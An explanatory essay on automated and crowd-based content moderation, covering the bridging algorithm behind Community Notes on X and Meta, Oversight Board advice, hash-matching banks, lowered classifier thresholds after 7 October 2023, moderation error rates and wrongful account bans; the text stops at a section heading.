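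Meta puts a published note under the post, and the post stays up and keeps its reach. The post's author can't remove the note but can ask different contributors to review it. New ratings can also lead to the note's removal during the first two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how notes on X can also disappear when later ratings change the result.

A note therefore restricts the author's speech much less than removal would, and less than a fact-check can. When fact-checkers rate a post false, Meta may reduce its distribution, stop recommending it and reject it as an ad, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. However, contributors can add notes to opinions and politicians' statements, which fact-checkers don't rate. Meta launched notes in the United States in March 2025 and ended fact-checking there three weeks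 later, according to Clubic's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*.

This change most exposes the people whom misleading posts are about. If a post falsely accuses an American of a crime but breaks no rule, she now depends on volunteers to notice it, and on enough of them from different sides to agree on a correction.

### Why X stopped counting votes

X, then called Twitter, originally showed a note if at least 84 per cent of those who rated it found it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). But contributors tended to approve of notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents.

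Contributors choose which notes to rate, so a note's raters are the people motivated to rate it. One side can't easily reach 84 per cent when many people from both sides take part. But if almost all the raters support one party and nine in ten of them like the note, it passes. Elon Musk's polls about suspended accounts had the same weakness.

On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced the vote count with a bridging algorithm, which estimates contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings and gives little credit for approval that those viewpoints would predict. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the core model, which in words is:

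predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The leniency term accounts for raters who approve of nearly everything. The program also gives every rater and every note a position on a line, with zero as the neutral point. The model adds the product of the two positions to its predicted rating, so the prediction is higher when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lower when they are on opposite sides. The helpfulness term captures the approval that leniency and position don't explain.

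The program infers positions from the ratings, without labels for who is conservative or liberal. It searches for the values of helpfulness, leniency and position that best reproduce those ratings, and it penalises large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness and leniency as for position, so where possible the program attributes approval to a shared viewpoint rather than to the note's quality.

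Suppose three quarters of raters belong to group A, with position +1, and one quarter to group B, with position −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the overall mean, leniency and the penalties.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in group A | 90% | 60% |
| Approval in group B | 10% | 60% |
| Approval among all raters | 70% | 60% |
| Note's position | +0.4 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.6 |

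For note 1, helpfulness plus position must equal 0.9 to match group A, and helpfulness minus position must equal 0.1 to match group B. The only solution is a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of 0.4. Both groups like note 2 equally, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.6. Bridging therefore favours note 2, even though note 1 would win on a count of votes.

The size of group A does not affect these scores. If A grew to 95 per cent of raters, note 1 would win 86 per cent of the votes and pass Twitter's old threshold, but its helpfulness would still be 0.5. In practice, the penalties weaken this protection when very few members of B have rated the note.

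### The cut-off and later additions

Bertani and colleagues put the cut-off for publication at a helpfulness of 0.40. The algorithm classes notes at −0.08 or below as unhelpful, and those in between stay in "Needs More Ratings". These values can't be compared with the 0.5 and 0.6 in the example, because X measures helpfulness after subtracting the overall mean and each rater's leniency.

Andreou and Sirivianos list conditions that X has since added. A note's position must be within 0.5 of neutral, and the note needs a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. X also runs extra models for particular topics and groups of users, but each one places people on a single line. X summarises these rules for ordinary users as a requirement that "enough contributors from different points of view" find the note helpful.

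X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and reproduced 99.7 per cent of the results. Meta started from the same code but told the Oversight Board that it could not say exactly how many ratings a note needs. A public comment to the Oversight Board in December 2025 complained that Meta had released neither its algorithm nor its ratings. Meta says it plans to publish data comparable to X's. Until it does, someone who receives a note on Facebook can't find out how opposed the people who approved it were.

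### Did contributors become less partisan?

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after Twitter changed the rule. Contributors had previously split into two distinct camps, but a measure of how neatly they divided fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after the change. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 per cent, so they disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the division between the camps less closely.

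The extra negativity may be partly because X lets newcomers write notes only after their ratings have matched the eventual outcome often enough. Spotting an obvious flaw in a note is quicker than checking that its sources support it, so voting "not helpful" is an easy way to qualify.

The comparison had no control group, and Twitter changed in other ways over those months. However, the results were similar for contributors active in both periods. The evidence that notes improved is weak. Ten independent evaluators scored 160 notes and rated the later ones higher on average, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

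### How many notes are published, and are they right?

Most proposed notes are never published. Andreou and Sirivianos examined 2.3 million notes on X that had at least five ratings each, and found that X had published 10.85 per cent of them. A study that the Oversight Board cites found a rate of 8.3 per cent among all notes proposed up to January 2025, including those with hardly any ratings. Meta reported a rate of about 6 per cent for its programme in September 2025.

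The low publication rate is a concern because accurate notes also go unpublished. Another study cited in the Board's opinion found that, among misleading posts for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, X never showed the note on 74 per cent. The share of notes that X publishes has also been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), which warns that note writers may give up if readers rarely see their work.

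*Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, reports that the notes that do appear tend to be accurate, at least in the fields researchers have checked. The Oversight Board found that some studies show crowds to be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers, while others show them to be less accurate. The algorithm measures whether people from both sides find a note helpful, not whether it is true, so a false note can appear if both sides share the same mistake.

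Contributors also rely on professional fact-checking organisations, which are the third most cited source in notes worldwide, according to one study the Board quotes. If Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers leaves these organisations with less money, contributors will have fewer reliable sources to link to.

### Too late for most readers

Estimates of the average delay on X vary widely. Jahangir reports 15 hours, Bertani and colleagues cite 26, and the Oversight Board also mentions a study that found 65.7. The studies cover different notes and periods, and a few very late notes can raise an average considerably. Late notes affect medians much less. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours for the first note to be written and another 7.2 for raters to reach a verdict. Bridging adds to the wait because a note needs raters from different sides, as *Timeliness,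 Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) points out, and they may not arrive together.

A typical post on X gets half its reposts within about six hours. If the number still to come keeps halving every six hours, 82 per cent of reposts happen within 15 hours and 95 per cent within 26. The 82 per cent figure fits Jahangir's report that a post has usually reached 80 per cent of its audience by the time a note appears.

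Published notes reduce reposts and make authors more likely to delete the post, according to research cited by Bertani and colleagues. But a note that halved all later reposts would prevent about 9 per cent of total reposts if it appeared after 15 hours, and only 2 or 3 per cent if it appeared after 26.

Some posts never get a note, even when the stakes are high. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five high-profile accounts that spread false information on X during the riots that followed the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, England. The accounts posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and one of those posts received a note.

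### Notes written by AI

One response to the shortage is to let AI systems write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both humans and language models write notes but only humans rate them, and X has adopted this arrangement. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers helped increase the number of helpful notes shown on X by 86 per cent. Most of the published AI notes were on posts for which no human had proposed one.

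*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared the researchers' own AI writer with human contributors to Community Notes. Raters approved 13 per cent of the AI writer's notes and 18 per cent of the humans'. They rejected 1 per cent of its notes outright, against 4 per cent of the humans'. The AI writer submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which makes the comparison of approval rates unfair to it. It still had a higher success rate than about 85 per cent of individual human writers, presumably because a few successful people write many of the human notes that get published.

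These figures measure what raters liked, so they can't show whether AI notes are more accurate. More notes also mean more work for the volunteers who rate them. The Oversight Board worries that AI systems trained on similar data will frame issues in similar ways and crowd out minority perspectives, and that manipulators could build models that favour their side while seeming neutral. Meta lets contributors use AI to draft notes but requires a human to submit them.

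### Are 900 notes fewer than 35 million labels?

Meta published about 900 Community Notes in the program's first six months in the United States, according to Jahangir, who attributes the figure to Meta's chief information security officer. Over a similar period in the European Union, Meta put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) cites the two numbers together as "Evidence of Systemic Failure". Neither number appears in the Oversight Board's opinion.

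The first number counts notes and the second counts posts. When fact-checkers rate a claim false, Meta's software also labels matching copies of the post, so a single fact-check can produce thousands of labels. Meta can also copy notes to matching posts if contributors agree. To equal the number of labels, each note would have had to appear on nearly 39,000 posts. The two programmes also served different populations, and fact-checking was several years old when Community Notes had barely started.

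A fair comparison would measure how many separate claims each system corrected, how quickly it corrected them, and how many people saw the corrections. Professional fact-checking may well do better, but the ratio of 900 to 35 million can't show by how much.

Meta's newer figures are hardly more useful. In September 2026 it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note that July. Mündges (2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*) points out that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor, or one for every 28 contributors. The figures do not show how many misleading posts went without a note, or how many people had read a post before its note appeared.

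### Where the Board would not introduce notes

In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board how to decide which countries to exclude when it expanded Community Notes, but did not ask whether notes were better than fact-checking. The Board received 23 public comments, consulted about 30 people at two roundtables, and published its advisory opinion on 26 March 2026. It named no countries to exclude, but described the conditions under which Meta should withhold the programme.

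| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta has shown that it can protect contributors' privacy |
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not introduce |
| History of large, coordinated disinformation networks | Leave out until tests show that the safeguards work |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |
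| Major election, where Meta finds its safeguards too weak | Do not introduce before or during the election |
| Languages that Meta can't adequately support | Delay |
| Violence driven by divisions that don't fit on a single line | Use extreme caution and test in simpler settings first |

The Board gave more weight to harm that notes could cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. A record of who rated what can reveal people's political opinions, and a repressive government may want that record. Organised groups could also distort the results. In one study, a coalition of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress the notes it targeted, though Andreou and Sirivianos describe such findings as coming from simulations. Meta says it has found no coordinated manipulation so far.

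One argument for including repressive countries is that, where the press is not free, anonymous contributors might be able to publish corrections to official claims that nobody else could print. The Board took this argument seriously but made inclusion conditional on contributors' safety, which seems right because they, rather than Meta, would bear the risk.

Meta had given the Board only general, confidential figures about its own programme, so the advice rests mostly on research about X. That is a reason to treat the list as provisional, and for Meta to publish its American results before expanding, as the Board's co-chairs later demanded.

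Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was implementing the advice "in part". It promised to update the Board on its criteria but did not mention the six-monthly reports the Board had requested. On 9 September it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The public can't see the notes during the tests, and fact-checking continues. Meta says it will move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident that notes work well.

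The International Fact-Checking Network objected to some of the countries Meta had chosen, citing the detention of dissidents in Nicaragua and documented disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026). According to Clubic, the Board's co-chairs said that some of the countries had some of the risks they had described, and that they had received no country-by-country assessment.

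Testing without publishing is a sensible way to find out whether the notes would be misleading, and the Board had asked for tests. But it does less to protect contributors' privacy, because a Nicaraguan who rates notes during the test leaves a record of her opinions with Meta even if no note is published.

### Does bridging protect minorities?

Bridging protects a minority in the situation it was designed for. In the worked example, group A can't use its numbers to put note 1 under posts by members of B. Twitter's old rule would have allowed that whenever enough members of A rated the note and enough members of B didn't.

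The same rule lets either side block a correction. If 95 per cent of A and 15 per cent of B approve of a note that accurately refutes a false claim about an election, its helpfulness is 0.55, lower than that of the lukewarm note 2. If the false claim is about a member of A, she gets no correction because B's supporters like the claim. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27 per cent of notes about scams, but only 7 per cent of those about immigration and 6 per cent of those about Israel and Gaza. Some of the unpublished notes were no doubt partisan or wrong, but raters agree least on the subjects where minorities are most likely to be the target.

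The protection also depends on which division the program finds. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that even in a country split between liberals and conservatives, contributors might mostly divide over a football star. The program would then require agreement between his fans and his critics, whatever their politics.

For any division that the model's line does not capture, the system goes back to counting votes. For example, 70 per cent of raters might trust the health authorities and 30 per cent might not, regardless of party. A note about vaccines might then win approval from 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. A model with a second line for trust would score the note's helpfulness at 0.55, halfway between the two groups' approval rates, while a model with only a line for party would score it at 0.65, its share of the total vote.

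A second line like this seems to exist. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding one made their model 6 per cent more accurate at predicting ratings it had not been fitted to, while adding a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and Ukraine are at the second line's extreme. They also found that, among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those closest to neutral on the second line but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral.

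Adding a second line would not necessarily get those notes published. Their helpfulness scores were low in both models, and some may have been poor. X would also have to decide how to use the extra information. It would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both divisions, and more if it accepted agreement across either one, including notes that one political side rejects.

A second line would not help a group that is too small to shape it. If the worked example included a group C, with 2 per cent of raters and a position of zero, a misleading note about C could win approval from 80 per cent of A, 80 per cent of B and nobody in C. Its helpfulness would be about 0.78, the highest score of any note in these examples, because A and B agree. The Oversight Board warned of this problem, saying that shared prejudice could serve as the "bridge" between larger groups. South Asian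 organisations had sent it examples from X in India, where religion, language and caste all divide people. The Board did not know how common the problem was but thought it plausible enough for Meta to investigate. The same problem could arise in Pakistan, where supporters of rival parties might well agree that somebody had committed blasphemy.

Members of C could also lose what influence they have. X's algorithm filters out raters whose judgements systematically differ from the consensus, according to Bertani and colleagues. The filter is useful against trolls, but it may also exclude someone from C who keeps rejecting notes that A and B both like.

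Speakers of small languages have a simpler problem, which seems to be mainly a shortage of raters. Notes in Greek on X had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8 per cent of the Greek notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.7 per cent, slightly above the overall rate. More Greek raters would therefore probably solve most of the problem. Recruiting more members of C would not solve C's problem unless C became large enough to affect where the line falls.

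Meta has one safeguard that does not depend on how many people find a note helpful. It removes notes that break its Community Standards, such as a note that reveals someone's address. But a politely worded falsehood about C may not break any rule. Members of C can ask for a review of a note on their own posts, and different contributors will then rate it, but C is still 2 per cent of the pool those contributors come from.

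## Automated removal of posts: a police cartoon in Colombia and the Israel-Hamas war

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a mock version of the national police crest in a comment. It showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground, and the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Meta's software removed the comment 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the comment had three views and no user reports. No majority or mobilised group had asked Meta to act. A system that Meta had built to protect the public removed the comment by mistake, and this restricted the user's right to criticise the police.

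### How a matching bank works

The cartoon was in a matching bank, which works in five steps:

1. A reviewer decides that an image breaks a rule and belongs in a bank. Under the policy on dangerous organisations, a second reviewer must agree.
2. Software converts the image into a string of data called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint.
3. The hash goes into a bank for a particular rule. The cartoon's went into one for criminal organisations.
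4. The software compares the hashes of other images with those in the bank. It can check images as people upload them, or search old posts, which is presumably how it found a comment from 2020.
5. If two hashes match, the software does whatever Meta has set that bank to do. It may delete the post, add a warning screen, or leave the post alone because the image is in a bank of permitted content.

To make a simple hash, a program could divide a picture into 64 squares and record a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. A resized copy would produce nearly the same 64 digits. Meta's hashes are more complicated, but a hash of an image still contains no information about the caption, who posted it or why. The software would therefore remove the same cartoon whether a protester, a newspaper or an admirer of the police posted it. The Center for Democracy & Technology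 (2022), an American digital rights group, pointed out to the Board that such a bank appeared to hold known content and was not a tool for detecting new examples. The software repeats a decision that people made earlier about another copy instead of judging each new post.

A bank can cause many wrongful removals even if nearly all its entries are correct. Suppose it holds 2,500 images, of which 2,499 belong there and match four posts each. The other is a popular political cartoon, added by mistake, that matches 10,000 posts. About half of the bank's removals will then be wrong. Requiring two reviewers to agree makes a wrong entry less likely, but it helps less if both misread the image for the same reason, as the reviewers of the Knin cartoon apparently did.

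### Why 210 successful appeals did not correct the bank

The Colombian user appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal, this time on the ground that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98 per cent) succeeded. But each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could go on matching other copies.

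Meta had a system that sent an alert when people successfully appealed against a banked image unusually often. An alert about the cartoon reached an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's comment, but nobody had reviewed the cartoon's entry a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff who could decide if the cartoon broke a rule. Meta said some delay was normal but did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

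Far fewer than 210 successful appeals should have been enough to trigger a review of the entry. If reviewers wrongly granted one in ten appeals against correct entries, the chance that the first five would all succeed by mistake would be one in 100,000. Reviewers can share a mistake, so five successes wouldn't prove that the entry was wrong, but they would justify asking a specialist. Counting successful appeals is also better than counting how many people want a post back, because an organised group couldn't trigger a review by filing thousands of appeals for a terrorist video if reviewers kept rejecting them.

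The Board asked Meta to do three things:

- reassess banked images that attract many appeals and many successful ones;
- set a time limit for removing wrong entries from the banks;
- publish how often it banks permitted content by mistake, separately for each policy.

Meta could also stop acting on an entry while a specialist reviews it. This would carry little risk for a cartoon but would be unacceptable for images of child abuse, so the rule would have to differ between banks.

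Meta took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties attached to them. It told the Oversight Board how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the total, saying the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. The Board could not check that claim because Meta had no measure at the time of how accurate its banks were for each policy. Meta later set up a working group to improve how it manages the banks. In December 2023 the Board was still reminding Meta to reassess entries that users frequently and successfully appealed.

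### Why companies automate removal

The strongest reason for automation is volume. People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If human reviewers spent ten seconds on each of 200 billion items, they would need about 556 million hours, or more than a million people working full time for the quarter. Ten seconds is also too short to understand most arguments.

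Software can also act sooner than a reviewer. It can block a known video at upload, before anyone sees it, whereas a reviewer can act only after the post has waited in a queue. Software also spares people from watching the worst material repeatedly. In the same quarter, Meta sent more than 1.6 million reports about shared or re-shared photos and videos of child sexual abuse to the American organisation that collects reports of child exploitation. Once a person has identified such a video, nobody else should have to watch it to confirm that another post is a copy.

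Newer systems may also make fewer mistakes. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that large language models were starting to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas. It was also using them to take permitted posts out of review queues, which gives reviewers more time for difficult ones. Meta has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the comparison. But human reviewers also make mistakes, such as adding the Colombian cartoon to the bank.

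### Lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel in which an estimated 1,200 people were killed and about 240 taken hostage. Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed more than 18,000 people by mid-December, according to United Nations figures based on data from Gaza's health ministry. People posted an exceptional number of violent images, and Meta had too few reviewers to handle them.

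Meta responded by lowering the thresholds of its classifiers, so that they removed posts on weaker evidence. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, under Meta's policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta also stopped giving users strikes when a matching bank removed a post automatically. It called the measures temporary, but more than two months later, on 11 December, it had not restored the old thresholds.

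The Board took up two removals from this period under a faster procedure, in which five members decide without public comments or a vote of the full Board. It announced the cases on 7 December and published both decisions 12 days later.

| | Hospital video | Hostage video |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Instagram | Facebook |
| Posted | Second week of November | About a week after the attack |
| What triggered removal | A classifier's score | A match with a banked video |
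| Human judgement before removal | None | On another copy of the video |
| Did it break the rule as written? | Meta could not be sure | Yes |
| Restored for | Adults, behind a warning screen | Adults, behind a warning screen |
| Recommended to other users? | No | No |

### The hospital video

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack. A classifier removed the post under the rule on graphic violence, which prohibited showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, and Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No human reviewed the post at either stage. Such an appeal offers little protection because a classifier that misjudged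 a post the first time will usually misjudge it again.

When Meta's staff looked at the video after the Board selected it, they could not tell whether any organs were visible. They concluded that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was drawing attention to the suffering. Meta's general policy allowed graphic images for that purpose, but its specific rule on organs did not let reviewers add a warning screen. The automated systems also did not seem to be set up to apply one in such cases, so a better classifier alone would not have solved the problem.

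The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal. It may well have contributed to other removals, but the evidence in this case is weak. If the classifiers gave the video a high score, the video could have crossed the old threshold too. Meta would need to publish the score and both thresholds to show whether it did.

Meta restored the post and added the video to a matching bank that keeps identical copies up behind a warning screen. Meta had used the same technology to remove every copy of the Colombian cartoon.

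### The hostage video

In the other video, a woman begs her kidnappers not to kill her as they drive her away on a motorbike. The user's caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta's rules prohibited showing visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, whatever the purpose. Its specialists had placed the video in a matching bank, and the software then removed the user's copy.

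The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* accepted that this ban was justified at first. The Geneva Conventions protect hostages from "public curiosity", Hamas was broadcasting videos of them, and people feared that it would stream executions. But families soon began sharing videos to demand the hostages' release, and the woman's own family used this one in its campaign. Others shared such footage to answer people who denied the atrocities. Hash matching can't detect this change in people's reasons for posting, because it only compares the images with those in the bank.

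Meta changed the rule in stages. Around 20 October it began allowing such videos behind a warning screen if people posted them to condemn the attack, inform others or call for the hostages' release. At first this applied only to accounts in its "cross-check" programme, which guarantees selected users extra human review. Meta extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, but only for new posts, and did not announce it until 5 December. Meta said it started with cross-check because it was short of reviewers. That is a practical reason, but it left ordinary users under a stricter rule than people on an internal list for nearly four weeks.

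The Board upheld the warning screens but said Meta should have extended the exception sooner. It also objected to Meta's refusal to recommend either video to other adults, since both drew attention to possible crimes and viewers could already choose whether to watch. Meta announced no change to this limit. According to PBS's *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, Meta said it would take no further action because it had already restored the content and the Board had made no recommendations.

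### What changes when a company moves a threshold

Neither decision gives figures for the old or new thresholds, so this example of such a change uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts break a rule. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 70 per cent of those posts and wrongly removes 0.1 per cent of the other 990,000. At a lower threshold, it catches 90 per cent of the posts that break the rule but wrongly removes 1 per cent of the others.

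| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Violating posts left up | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 990 | 9,900 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 88% | 48% |

Lowering the threshold removes 2,000 more violating posts and 8,910 more permitted ones, or about four and a half more wrongful removals for each additional correct one. The false positive rate is still only 1 per cent, but most removals are now mistakes because there are so many permitted posts.

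Choosing the threshold means weighing the interests of people whom missed posts would harm, such as the target of a threat, against those of people who lose posts that broke no rule. The lower threshold might be justified if the 2,000 additional posts were credible threats of murder, but it would be hard to justify if they were insults. In a war the groups can overlap, because someone in Gaza may need protection from threats and also need to see where the last strike landed.

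A crisis can strengthen the case for a lower threshold. If 100,000 of the million posts broke the rule, the lower threshold would catch 20,000 more of them but also remove 8,100 more permitted posts, and 91 per cent of its removals would be correct. The surge after 7 October therefore gave Meta a reasonable ground to lower its thresholds. Meta also had reason to raise them again promptly, since the same setting does much more damage relative to its benefits once a surge is over. The calculation assumes that the classifier stays as accurate as before, which is doubtful when many people are posting graphic images that the rules permit.

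Meta could also use both thresholds, automatically removing posts above the high one and sending those between the two to reviewers. In the original example, reviewers would receive 10,910 posts, which would take about 182 hours at a minute each. If reviewers were scarce, the software could put a warning screen over suspected graphic violence instead of deleting it, since a wrongly applied screen harms a speaker much less than a wrongful removal.

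Users could read Meta's rule on graphic violence but could not find out how high the software's confidence score had to be before it applied the rule. Meta has a fair reason to keep the exact thresholds secret, because people could adjust their posts to score just below them. That reason doesn't justify withholding the fact that thresholds have changed, or a rough estimate of how many permitted posts the change is likely to remove.

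### Who loses permitted posts

There is little evidence about which groups are most affected by mistakes. Before the war, the Oversight Board worried that Meta's errors in Israel and the Palestinian Territories might affect some groups more than others, and asked for an independent investigation. Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy. According to the Board, the investigation found "unintentional bias" in policy and practice that affected the human rights of Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. The finding predates the lower thresholds and covers more than classifiers, so it doesn't show who was most harmed by the changes of October 2023. The user who posted the hospital video accused Meta of bias against Palestinians, but a single removal can't establish that.

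Applying the new thresholds to every language did not guarantee equal treatment. A classifier may be less accurate in one language than another, and an average error rate can hide the difference. Suppose that users write 900,000 permitted posts in a large language, of which the system wrongly removes 0.1 per cent, and 90,000 in a small one, of which it wrongly removes 1 per cent. Each group loses 900 posts, and the overall error rate is 0.18 per cent. That is close to the large language's rate, but a permitted post in the small language is ten times as likely to be removed.

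Meta has done part of the work needed to detect such differences by checking, at the Board's request, whether the examples used to train its video classifiers for dangerous organisations covered enough languages, dialects and conflicts. Meta says they do and that it has worked to correct earlier gaps, but it is sharing the details only with the Board. Varied training examples make equal accuracy more likely but don't guarantee it, so the accuracy figures by language that the Board had already requested would be better evidence.

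### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes since January 2025

Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, the month before it narrowed its automated enforcement. It estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of these removals, excluding those made in response to large spam attacks, may have been wrong. It then switched off some inaccurate systems, raised thresholds and required several layers of review before some removals.

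| Period | Meta's figures on mistakes | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Mid-2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | higher again |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% of removals correct on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
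| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, except for a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% correct on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The fall in mistakes is less impressive than it looks, because Meta was also removing less. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and later removes 300 a day, 30 of them wrongly. Its mistakes fall by 80 per cent, but the share of removals that are wrong falls only from 15 to 10 per cent, and it now removes 270 violating posts a day instead of 850. Meta's figures fit this pattern, though they are hard to compare directly because the early reductions are for the United States and the later percentages are global.

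Mistakes also remain very common in absolute terms. According to Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes*, Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day in all. Meta stresses that this is less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. Both figures can be accurate, but the percentage is little help to someone whose post is missing. Progress can also reverse suddenly, as it did in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

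The latest percentages in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) combine different kinds of removal. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of Facebook posts for spam and fewer than 10 million for incitement. If 92 per cent of 300 million spam removals were correct but only 70 per cent of 8 million incitement removals were, the combined figure would still be 91 per cent. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company measures accuracy separately for narrower categories before adding up its mistakes. It could therefore publish much of what users need to know about the rules on political speech.

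Meta's staff also decide which removals count as mistakes, by labelling samples under Meta's own policies. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says two people may check a sample and a third may settle disagreements. This catches careless errors, but not a flaw in the instructions that all the reviewers follow.

### Did harassment increase?

Bullying and harassment rose slightly on Facebook in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Meta attributed this to a spike in March. It reported another rise in the third quarter but said this was largely due to changes in how reviewers labelled samples. Those changes also affected the figures for violent content, so the apparent tripling since 2024 is not a reliable measure of the increase. But some of the increase was real. Meta acknowledged in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that its efforts to reduce mistakes had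 increased violent content on Facebook. Meta later attributed the 2026 rise to world events.

The official figures probably understate the harm the changes did to some users. They include only posts that break the current rules, so an insult that Meta began allowing in January 2025 no longer counts as a violation. They are also averages over all views, while harassment is concentrated on particular people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report which found that, after the change, bullying and harassing comments aimed at American lawmakers rose from 15,700 to 39,900, and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The report attributed the increases to Meta's decision to search less actively for violations. That may be right, but the comparison can't rule out a rise in political anger or in the total number of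 comments as the cause. Researchers could better isolate the policy's effect by comparing harassment under the policies where Meta cut automated searches with harassment under those where it kept them.

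## Automated account bans of 2025 and 2026

From mid-2025, Facebook and Instagram users in many countries complained that Meta had disabled their accounts for things they had not done. Many said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. Someone who wrongly loses a post can usually write another, but a wrongful ban can take away years of photographs and messages, contact with friends, and a business's customers. A false accusation of child sexual exploitation may also continue to harm a teacher or parent after Meta has restored the account.

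### What Meta has admitted

People Over Platforms Worldwide's petition against the bans, *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, had 61,640 signatures by early April 2026. It demands human review of appeals, the return of people's data and independent audits, among other things. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many people lost accounts, since anyone could sign and many banned users will never have seen the petition.

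The organisers also list press reports from eight countries. In Australia, a business owner reportedly lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation after posting a video of her dogs. In Canada, Meta falsely flagged a teacher for the same offence, and reinstated the teacher and apologised only after the broadcaster CBC intervened. These cases show that mistakes happened and that press intervention could get one corrected, but not how common the mistakes were, because journalists choose the most convincing complaints.

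Meta has admitted much less than the petition alleges. It apologised to the teacher, and British newspapers on the organisers' list reported that it was fixing a technical error after mass suspensions, which had also affected Facebook groups. A South Korean legislator said that Meta Korea had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions there, but this is second-hand and concerns only one country. These reports do not establish how many accounts were wrongly suspended or whether the suspensions had a common cause.

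Users suspect that software made most of the decisions and then rejected their appeals without human review. They have some grounds for this. Meta's system did automatically reject an appeal in the Gaza hospital video case, and many banned users say they received a refusal within moments. The petition also calls the bans "a cover-up", but it gives no evidence that Meta intended to remove innocent people.

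### Did demands to protect children cause the bans?

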